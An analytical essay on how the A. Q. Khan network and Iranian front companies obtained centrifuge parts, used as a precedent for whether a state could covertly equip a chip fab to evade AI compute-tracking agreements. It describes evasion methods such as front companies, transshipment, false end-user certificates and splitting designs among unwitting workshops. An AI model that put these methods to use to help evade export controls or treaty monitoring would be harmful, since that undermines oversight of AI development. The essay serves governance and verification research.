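# Illicit centrifuge procurement networks as a precedent for covertly equipping a chip fab

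## What a centrifuge plant and a chip fab need, and the argument from one to the other

Illicit centrifuge procurement networks were loose groups of buyers, brokers, workshops and shippers who obtained uranium enrichment equipment for governments that wanted to hide the purpose of the purchases. From the 1970s on, such networks supplied Pakistan, and later Iran and Libya, despite laws restricting the trade. Their history is relevant to proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), several of which depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are. A chip factory hidden from the other parties to an agreement, a *covert fab*, would make chips that nobody had counted. If a network could equip a secret enrichment plant, perhaps one could also equip a covert fab. The strength of that inference depends heavily on what each kind of plant needs.

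### What a centrifuge plant consists of

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter isotope that, unlike uranium-238, readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a somewhat higher proportion of uranium-235, and nuclear weapons need a far higher one. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a *gas centrifuge*, which has a cylindrical rotor that spins very fast inside a casing emptied of air. The heavier molecules move towards the rotor wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the axis. Two outlet lines draw off the gas, one carrying a stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and the other a slightly poorer one. A single machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them in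 a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer stream up to the next and its poorer stream back down.

The speed of the rotor determines what goods such a plant needs. The rotor's material has to be strong for its weight, which in practice has meant high-strength aluminium or *maraging steel*, a very strong alloy that aerospace firms also buy. The rotor turns on bearings with almost no friction, and magnets help hold it upright without touching it. Power supplies called inverters provide the high-frequency current that its electric motor requires. Pumps, pipes and valves maintain the vacuum. One centrifuge of the more advanced Pakistani type has around 100 parts (Laufer 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). Libya ordered components for 10,000 of them, or roughly a million parts.

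Those million parts were of only about a hundred types, each made in large numbers. A cascade can also be built one block at a time, and it is normally designed to tolerate the failure of a machine. If a delivery contains too few of every part, the buyer can still build a smaller plant that enriches uranium.

### How a fab makes a chip

A *chip fab* (short for fabrication plant) starts from wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, and builds circuits on them layer by layer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the cycle in *How AI Chips Are Made*. One machine deposits a film of material on the wafer. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a *lithography machine* projects ultraviolet light onto it through a photomask, a kind of stencil that carries the circuit pattern. Developing the coating opens gaps in it. An etching tool removes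 the film beneath the gaps, and cleaning tools wash away the remaining coating. At other points, ion implanters drive small amounts of other elements into the silicon to change how it conducts, and polishing machines flatten the surface. The fab repeats these steps until the transistors are complete, then runs a similar cycle many more times to build the metal wiring above them. A separate plant usually cuts, tests and packages the chips.

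According to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, and these *chipmaking tools* account for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. Many tools cost $5–10 million each. The most expensive, at nearly $400 million, is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength and print coarser patterns. A fab also has to keep buying *consumables* (gases, chemicals, wafers and parts that wear out) for as long as it runs.

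The number of steps matters because errors compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip takes 500 steps and each step succeeds independently 99.9 per cent of the time. About 61 chips in 100 would work. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time, fewer than one in 100 would. This is why a fab continually monitors its wafers for defects. It also means that a set of tools that each work tolerably well may still produce almost no working chips.

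An enrichment plant is largely made up of many copies of one machine, so a buyer who obtains nine tenths of the centrifuges on order can run nine tenths of the plant. A fab passes each wafer through a sequence of different machines, and a buyer who is missing a tenth of the types of tool, and has no substitute for them, cannot finish a wafer.

### The terms of controlled trade

Governments restrict the sale of goods for both kinds of plant through *export controls*, laws that require a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods abroad. A control may apply to the item, the buyer or the use. According to IAPS, the American rules on chipmaking tools include all three types: an exporter needs a licence to send an EUV machine to any buyer, to send any equipment to a listed company such as the Chinese firm Huawei, and to send other machines if the authorities suspect that the importer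 will use them to make advanced chips.

Controls on buyers and uses exist largely because of *dual-use goods*, which have both an ordinary use and a weapons-related or otherwise restricted one. Licensing officers can't tell which use a vacuum pump is meant for without knowing where it is going, so they often ask for an *end-user certificate*, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. The certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. It can be signed by a *front company*, which appears to buy for itself but is buying for a customer it conceals, or by a firm in a third country that the goods will only pass through (*transshipment*).

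One transaction in Laufer's chronology illustrates most of these. In December 2001 an associate of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had built Pakistan's enrichment programme, signed a $13 million contract with a Malaysian engineering firm for 25,000 aluminium components. The firm shipped them to front companies in Dubai, and its representatives later maintained that they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry there, although the real customer was Libya. *Interdiction*, which means stopping and seizing a shipment on its way to the buyer, came in October 2003, when a German ship was carrying components for 1,000 centrifuges on the last leg to Libya.

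### Why a hidden fab would matter

AI developers train their most capable systems on thousands of specialised chips, so counting chips is a convenient way to monitor an agreement on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, the coalition would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be kept in a monitored facility, and would track each new chip from the fab onwards.

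The second of these measures makes the first much easier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the start. Any chips the search misses will then wear out, typically within a few years, as Scher and colleagues note. The same reasoning underlies Plan A, a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and they treat the missing 1.5 per cent as a danger that would take more than a decade to develop. A covert fab would undermine this reasoning, because the hidden stock would grow instead of shrinking, at a rate outsiders could only guess.

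Most people who have considered the possibility think it remote. Scher and colleagues call the AI chip supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate", though they add that China already has an emerging one of its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates covertly building a supply chain as very difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and hold that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such fabs are too large and too complex to build in secret, but they expect the obstacle to weaken if dangerous AI comes to require less computing power. These are judgements, stated briefly and resting mostly on how few firms the supply chain contains. The nuclear record gives some reason to press them harder. International inspectors originally concentrated on the nuclear sites that states had declared, and, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear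 Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts, that system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. (The weapons programmes behind them were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.)

At present nobody needs a covert fab to get chips illicitly, because smuggling finished chips is easier. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. An agreement that tracked chips closely enough to end this smuggling would make a covert fab worth its cost.

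### The argument from precedent and its five conditions

Procurement networks equipped secret enrichment programmes despite export controls. A chip fab, like an enrichment plant, is a set of goods that somebody sells, so a procurement network could equip a covert fab.

Both premises are roughly true, but the first needs a qualification, because equipping a programme does not guarantee that it will enrich uranium. Pakistan did enrich uranium, while Libya gave up its programme in 2003 with some of its orders still undelivered. The conclusion follows from the premises only if the five circumstances that let the networks succeed also hold for a fab.

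1. The network can buy the goods as parts or materials that have ordinary uses.
2. Several firms sell each item, or the buyer can make it.
3. The plant can run without its sellers after delivery.
4. The designs and the know-how can move to the buyer.
5. The purchases go unnoticed for long enough.

Parts with ordinary uses are easier to buy because an honest seller may agree to supply them. The Malaysian firm could mistake centrifuge parts for oil and gas equipment, or at least claim that it had. The maker of a complete centrifuge or a lithography machine could do neither. A refusal also matters less when there are many sellers. Laufer records that Khan left the Netherlands in December 1975 with contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge components and materials. One suspicious supplier was therefore only an inconvenience. When a single firm makes an item, that firm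 or its government can block the sale, and the buyer must go without unless it can build the item at home.

Nuclear histories tend to end at delivery, so it is easy to overlook whether the buyer can keep the equipment running without the seller. A seller who must keep sending engineers and spare parts can withdraw them, and each visit gives the engineers a chance to see what the machine is doing. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) found that gaps in the rules on servicing after sale let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools. The tools evidently need outside support, and so far their owners have been able to get it.

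Khan also took copied blueprints, which would have been less useful if he had not worked for a subcontractor of the consortium whose centrifuges they described. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists talent and know-how as an input to chipmaking separate from tools, materials and written knowledge. Much of it is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and that drawings and manuals do not convey. This skill moves with the people who have it, so a network that deals in goods may have no way to supply it.

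Secrecy has to last until the plant works. Laufer dates Pakistan's first component purchases to August 1975 and its first enrichment of uranium to April 1978. The United States cut off aid a year later, after its intelligence services had learned of the plant. But Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan since the early 1970s, and American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep monitoring him. The purchases only had to escape the notice of anyone both able and willing to stop them, and the parties to an AI agreement might well be more willing than the governments of the 1970s were.

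The conditions can partly substitute for one another. A buyer who makes a part at home does not need several sellers, and a large stock of spares delays the effects of having none. But a fab cannot finish a wafer with one type of tool missing, so the first two conditions must hold for every indispensable tool and material. Much also depends on what the fab is for. Making modest quantities of older chips is a far smaller undertaking than matching the leading manufacturer, and which would be enough depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs.

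### Three kinds of buyer

The answer also depends on the buyer. A state with little industry has to obtain nearly everything abroad, including the people. It has no workshop that could make a missing part, and no electronics industry whose everyday orders would make a delivery of chipmaking chemicals look normal. Libya is the obvious model. Khan's network sent it 20 assembled centrifuges and components for 200 more before Libya ordered 10,000.

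An industrial state without toolmakers is better placed. It has engineers, chemical firms, machine shops and perhaps a few fabs making ordinary chips, so it can make some items itself and has legitimate reasons to import others. But none of its firms can build the hardest tools, so it depends on the same few sellers as everyone else. The two kinds of buyer overlap. Pakistan in the 1970s was poor and bought much of its equipment in Europe, yet within three years of Khan's return it had working centrifuge prototypes of its own, adapted from a German design.

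China has its own toolmakers and is trying to replace the whole foreign supply chain. IAPS judges that it has so far caught up only in simpler work such as packaging and testing, still relies on stockpiled imports for lithography, and will make only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips in 2026 as American companies. The House Select Committee says China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment. Chinese toolmakers may narrow the gap with foreign ones. In December 2025 Semafor, citing a Reuters investigation, reported that former ASML engineers in China had built a prototype EUV machine, partly from components of older ASML machines, in a project that aims to produce working chips by 2028. A tool that a Chinese firm builds for a Chinese fab crosses no border and needs no export licence. To the extent that China can equip a fab this way, it needs no procurement network, and the obstacle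 to a covert fab there would be keeping a large domestic project secret from treaty partners who were looking for it.

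## How the Khan network obtained designs, materials and parts

### The designs and the supplier list

While working for a subcontractor, Khan copied blueprints from Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. According to a 1980 Dutch government report, he visited Urenco's plant at Almelo in May 1972 and had an office there by late 1974. The blueprints described a Dutch centrifuge with an aluminium rotor, which Pakistan adapted as the P-1, and a German centrifuge with a maraging steel rotor, from which Pakistan developed the more advanced P-2.

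His list of nearly 100 suppliers may have saved Pakistan as much time as the blueprints did. A drawing shows what to make, whereas the list named firms that were already making it. Those firms needed little instruction, and an order from Pakistan could look like more of their usual business. Khan also went on adding to his collection of technical information into the late 1970s, according to Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*. (David Albright, a physicist, runs the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, which has published much of what outsiders know about the network.)

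Khan bought through a group of trusted agents, several of them old schoolmates. The rotor is the most demanding part of a centrifuge, and the Dutch government found that in 1976 two Dutch firms exported 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes of maraging steel to Pakistan. This was within about a year of Khan's return from the Netherlands, where he had learned about centrifuges.

Pakistan often bought through front companies. In a 1999 interview with the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Ahram*, cited by exportcontrols.info, a website on illicit nuclear procurement, Khan said that his programme had depended mainly on offshore front companies, including some in Japan and Singapore. He said they charged a commission of 15 to 25 per cent of the original price. The figure is Khan's own, and he liked to advertise his exploits. If it is roughly right, concealment added at most about a quarter to the price, which was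 unlikely to deter a government that wanted nuclear weapons.

Some of Pakistan's maraging steel came through a Pakistani middleman based in Britain. A former inspector told exportcontrols.info that the man had supplied at least 57 tonnes to the enrichment plant at Kahuta. More is known about a similar deal he made for Iraq in 1988. The Iraqis had first approached a French dealer, who could not get an export licence and introduced them to the middleman. He ordered 106 tonnes from an Austrian steelmaker, which needed no licence because of a gap in Austrian law. The steelmaker believed the middleman was buying for Pakistan, but 100 tonnes went by ship to Dubai and then overland to Iraq.

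Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2006 that Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme still relied on foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments. Kerr's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks* (2005) describes one example. In 2003 a dealer in South Africa had American firms ship him three oscilloscopes, which can record data from weapons tests, and re-exported them to two companies in Pakistan. He later pleaded guilty in an American court. These shipments came nearly three decades after Khan returned to Pakistan, which suggests that a covert fab might also need outside suppliers for a long time.

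### From buying to selling

Pakistan had abandoned the P-1 in favour of the P-2 by about 1985. Khan then had surplus machines, drawings and suppliers who wanted more work. Albright and Hinderstein think he began selling mainly for profit and to keep his collaborators in business, though he was also hostile to Western controls on nuclear technology and sympathetic to pan-Islamism.

Iran appears to have been Khan's first major customer, in 1987. It told inspectors that it had taken only part of what he offered, chiefly centrifuge designs and sample machines. A larger sale followed in 1994 or 1995. The main witness is Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had got to know Khan while selling air conditioning to his laboratory. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published the account Tahir later gave to the country's police. Tahir said that Khan had asked him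 to forward two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. He said the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and went to a flat Khan used when visiting Dubai.

Albright's institute estimated that the parts sent to Iran in the mid-1990s were enough for roughly 500 P-1 machines, Dawn reported in *Khan network supplied n parts made in Europe Southeast Asia*. If this estimate and the reported price are right and refer to the same sale, Iran paid about $6,000 a machine for equipment Pakistan no longer wanted. Iran also received drawings of the P-2 by 1995 or 1996, and by its own account met members of the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999. Albright and Hinderstein judge that Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without this help.

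Not every approach led to a sale. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary who claimed to represent Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a weapon design and help with enrichment. He said Khan could also obtain materials from Western Europe through a company in Dubai. Officials in Iraq's weapons programme suspected a trap and asked for a sample, which they later said never arrived. The offer came to light only because United Nations inspectors found Iraqi memoranda about it in 1995. Pakistan and Khan both denied making it.

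Least is known about the sales to North Korea. Khan travelled there, and North Koreans visited his laboratory until at least 2001. In 2004 he confessed to selling North Korea nuclear technology, and Albright and Hinderstein consider the evidence strong that the country received centrifuge parts and know-how. But North Korea was then denying that it had a centrifuge programme, and inspectors lacked the access they needed to establish what it had bought or who had arranged the deals.

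Libya is a better case to study because it gave up its programme in December 2003 and opened its limited records to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Tahir dated Libya's first approach to 1997, but the agency found that the relationship was older. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, and Libya declined because it did not have the people or the industry to use it. It changed its mind between 1989 and 1991 and ordered P-1 equipment, but much of it stayed in storage in Dubai because of the United Nations embargo of 1992. Iranian scientists later told the agency that they had seen some of this equipment there and taken delivery of it. Libya left these dealings out of the history it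 gave inspectors in 2003 and admitted them only after members of the network had talked.

### The Libyan order

Libya went back to the network in 1995 and received its first small batch of centrifuges, all P-1s, two years later. In September 2000 it received two sample P-2s. It then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein calculated that a plant of that size could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten nuclear weapons a year. The order also covered vacuum equipment, pipework, electrical drives and the apparatus for feeding gas into the cascades and drawing it off. Libya also wanted a machine shop, known as Workshop 1001, to make its own centrifuge parts.

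Pakistan did not have 10,000 spare P-2 centrifuges to sell, so the network had to have new ones made. The IAEA lists 13 countries through which the network obtained or shipped the goods: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. IAEA inspectors, the Malaysian police and Albright's institute have between them traced the sources of most of the main items.

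| Item | Where it came from | What reached Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Casings and other aluminium parts for the P-2 | Malaysia | Large numbers |
| Motors and frequency converters | Turkey, with some parts from elsewhere in Europe | Some |
| Steel rotors for the P-2 | No maker identified | Two samples only |
| Equipment to feed and withdraw gas for the P-2 plant | Probably South Africa | None |
| Machine tools for Workshop 1001 | Mostly Spain and Italy | Most of what the workshop needed |
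| Uranium hexafluoride | Disputed | About 2 of 20 tonnes |

The total Libya paid for all this is uncertain. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency's 2008 report does not give a total. Some of the smaller sums are public. The Malaysian police valued the contract for aluminium parts at about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million at the exchange rate of the time. Laufer's figure of $13 million appears to be the ringgit amount mislabelled as dollars. The Los Angeles Times reported in *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* (2004) that German authorities had accused one intermediary of receiving $4.25 million for his part in the project.

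The Malaysian contractor was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a factory with about 30 permanent staff outside Kuala Lumpur. Tahir had first planned to have the parts made in Turkey, but changed his mind in 2001 and offered SCOPE the work as an order for the oil and gas industry. He also provided a full-time technical consultant from April 2002, Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner imported and installed the machine tools, most of them ordinary computer-controlled models from Britain and France. SCOPE's records show that it made 14 kinds of part and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. According to Albright's institute, SCOPE's contract covered up to 15 per cent of the components the network was seeking for Libya, which is consistent with 14 kinds of part if a P-2 has roughly 100.

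SCOPE bought about 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal dealer. The dealer had bought the metal from suppliers and brokers in Europe and Russia. The invoices and faxes in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) show that much of it arrived as *preforms*, pieces already machined close to shape, so SCOPE did not have to make these parts from raw metal. In early 2002 Tinner had SCOPE send the dealer drawings of 15 defective tubes, and the dealer asked one of its own brokers for a discount because about a fifth of the tubes delivered were of poor quality. These were ordinary complaints for industrial customers, and the parties made them openly by fax.

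The same papers trace one part, the housing for the centrifuge's motor, across most of the network and at least five countries. In November 2001 SCOPE's predecessor company bought aluminium preforms for the housings and had them sent to a Swiss workshop, which cut them to their final shape. The housings then went to Turkey, where another contractor fitted the motors. Turkish workshops also assembled the frequency converters that would drive the motors, using components imported from elsewhere in Europe. The finished units went to Dubai with false end-user certificates, and network members repackaged them there for Libya.

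### Rotors and bearings

The IAEA confirmed in 2008 that none of the P-2 parts Libya received under its large order were rotating ones. This was a serious gap because aluminium casings are useless without rotors.

The network seems to have been able to get aluminium rotors made for the older P-1. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004) records that most of the parts for the 200 unassembled P-1s came from a "supplier State", evidently Pakistan, but that the rotors and magnets did not. Albright's institute traced the rotor tubes to a Malaysian company near SCOPE. The invoice for the metal is from June 2002, five years after the first deliveries, so the network may have taken that long to find someone to make the rotors.

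The P-2 needed maraging steel instead, both for the rotor tubes and for the bellows, a flexible section partway along the rotor. SCOPE did not work with this steel, and the Malaysian police said the company had neither the equipment nor the knowledge to make rotating parts. Albright's institute could not identify any workshop that had agreed to make the rotors and bellows, and concluded that the network had had trouble finding one. The only steel rotors known to have come from the network were the samples. Libya received two, and *P2 Rotor Assembly*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, shows one of them. One of the two sample centrifuges lacked the surface coating that protects it from corrosion by uranium hexafluoride.

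The network may have meant Libya to make the parts that the network could not supply. Tahir told the police that Workshop 1001 was for parts that Libya could not obtain from abroad, and Albright's institute likewise suspected that the workshop would have to make whatever the network could not deliver. According to Tahir, a British associate of Khan's supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use the lathe. Inspectors also found a few unfinished maraging steel tubes in Libya with the same diameter as the P-2's rotor. Libya said that they dated from the early 1980s, long before its order, and could not explain where they had come from. Somebody had evidently been willing to sell Libya such tubes then, but twenty years later a much larger and better-connected operation had not managed to supply them in quantity.

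There is less evidence about the bearings. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog by arms control specialists, summarises a report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that a Dutch businessman sent 10,000 preforms for the bottom bearing to an institute in Rawalpindi in 2001. Western officials believed they were meant for P-1 centrifuges in Iran, Libya or possibly North Korea. The number matches Libya's order, but that order was for P-2s, so the preforms may have been for another customer. The claim rests partly on unnamed intelligence sources, and the Dutch court that dealt with the businessman's exports did not mention this shipment. If the report is accurate, the network obtained bearings the same way it obtained casings, as half-made pieces that somebody else would finish.

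The network did well with parts that a competent machine shop could make from a drawing. But when the Libyan programme ended, it had not obtained the steel rotors, which required a controlled material and an unusual skill. This limits how much the Libyan case can support the argument that a fab could be equipped covertly, because a fab would need many more parts like the rotors.

### How the network divided the work

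Tahir described the Khan network as a loose group of middlemen without a rigid hierarchy, and denied that it had a head or a deputy head. Albright gave a similar description at an event summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), adding that most of the members were motivated by money. Albright and Hinderstein call the network's library of centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals the key to its success. Libya gave the IAEA two compact disks, one with a full set of P-1 drawings and instructions for assembly and testing, and the other with similar material for the P-2.

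The network had a complete set of drawings, so it could give each workshop only the pages it needed. Tinner collected his drawings from SCOPE's staff whenever they finished a component, and told them he was protecting trade secrets. Many staff also recalled that he erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his personnel file. Nobody at SCOPE appears to have found the earlier precautions odd. Contractors are often secretive about designs, and a firm that makes a few parts of a machine rarely needs to know what the rest looks like.

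Libya had bought designs from a different intermediary in much the same way in the 1980s. The IAEA interviewed engineers who in 1986 worked on detailed plans for four nuclear facilities, including a small plant for separating plutonium. The engineers must have known what they were designing, but their employer did not tell them who the client was, only that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate.

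A workshop that knows little can't reveal much and is easier to replace. When Tahir moved the aluminium work from Turkey to Malaysia, he needed a factory with suitable machine tools, or space for them, and a consultant who knew what the parts should be like. The factory did not need experience with centrifuges. The second of the five conditions held for the aluminium parts because so many factories could have made them.

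The choice of countries also helped the network. It looked for places with enough industry to make the parts and officials who were unlikely to ask about them, and it found some inside the export control system as well as outside it. Malaysia was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, and Malaysian police concluded that no national law covered the parts SCOPE had made. Turkey and South Africa were members, but neither government enforced the rules it had accepted. According to Albright and Hinderstein, membership even made the network's work easier, because firms in those two countries could import goods from other members with practically no check on what they would do with them.

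Most of the goods found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once. Dubai's free-trade zone imposed few meaningful checks, and goods could change owner there on paper. SCOPE's parent company said the buyer of its parts was a Dubai firm called Gulf Technical Industries. The police found that a shipment addressed to Gulf Technical in August 2002 had gone to a second Dubai firm on Tinner's instructions, and that the four main shipments had gone to a third. They found no document at SCOPE that mentioned Libya.

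A network like this can keep operating for a time after its central figure is removed. Arms Control Wonk's *Khan Network Remained Active in 2004* (2005) quotes a Swiss police report on two attempts to export Russian aluminium tubes in 2004, both of which the authorities prevented. One, for 60 tonnes through a Swiss front company, came in March, a month after Khan's arrest. Some of Libya's orders had also gone missing by then, and officials in Washington worried that another buyer had them, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya* (2004).

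The method is demanding because someone must have the drawings for the whole machine, know how to divide it into parts, and be able to tell a good part from a bad one. The Khan network could do this because its designs came from Urenco through a programme that had built and run the machines. A network that wanted to have chipmaking tools made in pieces would need equivalent drawings and expertise from inside a toolmaker.

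### What the suppliers knew

Investigators broadly agree that some suppliers knew more than others. The Malaysian police thought that some understood what they were selling, generally Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. They thought that others did not, because some of the parts resembled equipment for oil drilling or water treatment. Albright similarly holds that Khan manipulated most of the companies, which took part unwittingly, but he and Hinderstein add that many had little reason to check the cover stories they heard. Some firms may therefore have been ignorant because they preferred not to ask.

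SCOPE's case shows how hard it is to tell whether a supplier knew what its parts were for. Its workers told the Taipei Times (2004) that the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and its parent company said the same in a statement reported in *Scomi sullied Libyan nuclear scandal* (Energy News Bulletin). The police accepted this account. They showed photographs of the seized components to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board, whose experts could not confirm what the parts were for and thought that they "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". SCOPE had also packed the parts in boxes with its own logo, which a firm knowingly supplying a secret weapons programme would have had good reason to avoid.

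There are reasons for caution about the police's conclusions, however. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the prime minister's son controlled the company, and the prime minister had ordered the investigation. The police report is also defensive in tone. It dwells on how little SCOPE had made, gives the number of component types as 14 in one place and 12 in another, and puts most of the blame on Europeans. It describes the aluminium that SCOPE bought as uncontrolled, and therefore no cause for suspicion. The invoice of June 2002, addressed to Tinner at SCOPE, contradicts this. It included high-strength tubes for P-1 rotors, which Albright's institute notes are on the control lists for dual-use nuclear goods. This does not prove that the managers knew about Libya, since the order was Tinner's and another company machined the tubes, but at least one purchase should have prompted questions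 from the seller, if not from SCOPE.

The suppliers in South Africa had a weaker case. Two men arrested there in 2004 said they had believed their equipment was for a water purification plant in a country they could not name. A magistrate found their explanation lacked "the ring of truth", partly because one of them had experience in the nuclear industry. The water-plant story was similar to the oil-and-gas story, but an experienced engineer can infer more about the intended use of a large assembly of pipes and valves for handling uranium hexafluoride than a machinist can about that of an aluminium flange.

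The Tinner family was much more central to the network. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer*, which draws on the successful Swiss prosecution of three family members, describes how they gave Libya extensive technical data and training, which authorities hardly noticed for years. Anyone who taught Libyan technicians about centrifuges had to know what the machines were. In general, the people who supplied knowledge had to know the purpose, unlike many of those who supplied metal.

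### What Pakistan's government knew

Nobody disputes that Khan's earlier buying was for a state weapons programme, but whether his government approved the later sales is contentious. In February 2004 Khan confessed to the sales and said he had acted alone, without the knowledge of any Pakistani government. The United States repeatedly said that it had no evidence of official involvement. According to Albright and Hinderstein, many experts doubted the confession and suspected it was meant to spare the government embarrassment.

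What Khan sold gives some reason to doubt that he acted without official help. The machines for Iran and the first ones for Libya came from Pakistan's own enrichment programme, and at least one of the casings that inspectors examined in Libya had been in service until 1987. Tahir said that in 2001 and 2002 Khan had told him of centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride being flown directly from Pakistan to Libya. It is difficult to see how such cargo could leave a guarded weapons laboratory unless some officials were helping or ignoring it. But Albright's institute reported that members of the network had been able to remove the retired machines in secret, and the $3 million from Iran went to Khan's flat in Dubai rather than to any ministry. Khan was also a national hero who ran the country's most important military project, so officials may have thought it wiser not to supervise him closely.

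Whether the Pakistani government knew of the transfers or approved them may differ from one customer to another. Albright and Hinderstein think it is more likely to have done so for North Korea than for any other customer, but even there the evidence is thin. American officials said in 2005 that Libya's uranium hexafluoride had come from North Korea through Pakistani brokers who knew where it was going, though they again denied having evidence that the Pakistani government had authorised the transfer. Government sources who spoke to Kerr's magazine doubted that the material came from North Korea. By 2008 the IAEA had traced the cylinders' route but still could not confirm where the material was from.

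Pakistan could have settled some of these questions but chose not to. It let the IAEA send Khan written questions and supplied some centrifuge parts for testing, but as of 2006 it had not let any outsider interview him and had prosecuted none of the Pakistanis it had detained. American governments had reason not to press Pakistan too hard, since they wanted its cooperation on other matters.

What kind of precedent the network sets depends on whether officials helped Khan, which is uncertain. If he acted without official help, a few insiders and private contractors got partway to equipping a foreign enrichment plant. If officials did help, the network had state protection, and a purely private one might have achieved less. Either way, it relied on designs and sample machines from Pakistan's enrichment programme, which had taken a government many years to build.

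## How Iranian front companies bought centrifuge materials

Khan's network sold Iran drawings, sample machines and parts for perhaps 500 centrifuges, but Iran wanted many more. By early 2013 it had installed 89 cascades of the IR-1, its version of the P-1, at its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, according to Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2020), in *Illicit Trade Networks*. That is about 15,000 machines. Iran built them itself, but it could not make all the metals, fibres and instruments it needed. Fewer firms would sell to it after the disclosure of Natanz in 2002 and the United Nations sanctions that began in 2006. Iran had to buy fewer kinds of goods than Libya did, but it had to keep buying them for as long as the plants ran.

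### The chain of buyers

A typical order passed through several firms before it reached a supplier. It began with a state body such as Kalaye Electric, a subsidiary of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran that worked on centrifuges, or TESA, the state company that makes them. Officials there gave the order to a private Iranian company they trusted. That company often handed it to a trading firm, which looked for a broker abroad. The broker lied to the supplier about the customer, and the supplier might never see the state body's name.

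Some intermediaries were front companies, but others had real businesses. Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran manufacturer founded in 1993, made equipment for the oil and gas industry and kept its centrifuge work secret. An enquiry from Eyvaz about industrial parts would have looked ordinary, at least until the European Union sanctioned the company in 2011.

The traders worked for profit, and Albright and colleagues describe Iranian trading companies undercutting and betraying one another to win contracts from the centrifuge programme. This competition gave the state a choice of brokers and made it easier to replace one who was arrested. But everyone in the chain took a commission, and the Iranian customers were slow to pay, partly because sanctions made it hard to move money abroad.

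One broker falsely claimed that carbon fibre was for natural gas tanks, and others said that vacuum gauges were for medical equipment. Buyers also tried other countries when sellers became more careful. In early 2009, after a new restriction stopped it from buying gauges directly in Britain, Eyvaz suggested trying the British manufacturer's agent in China.

### Replacing steel with carbon fibre

The IR-1 has an aluminium rotor with maraging steel bellows, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges*. The P-2 needed the steel for its rotor tubes as well. Iran had trouble with this material. It told IAEA inspectors that the contractor it hired to work on the P-2 had decided he could not make the steel rotors. Years later, in 2012, American prosecutors alleged that an Iranian trader, Parviz Khaki, had tried to obtain maraging steel from the United States through a contact in China.

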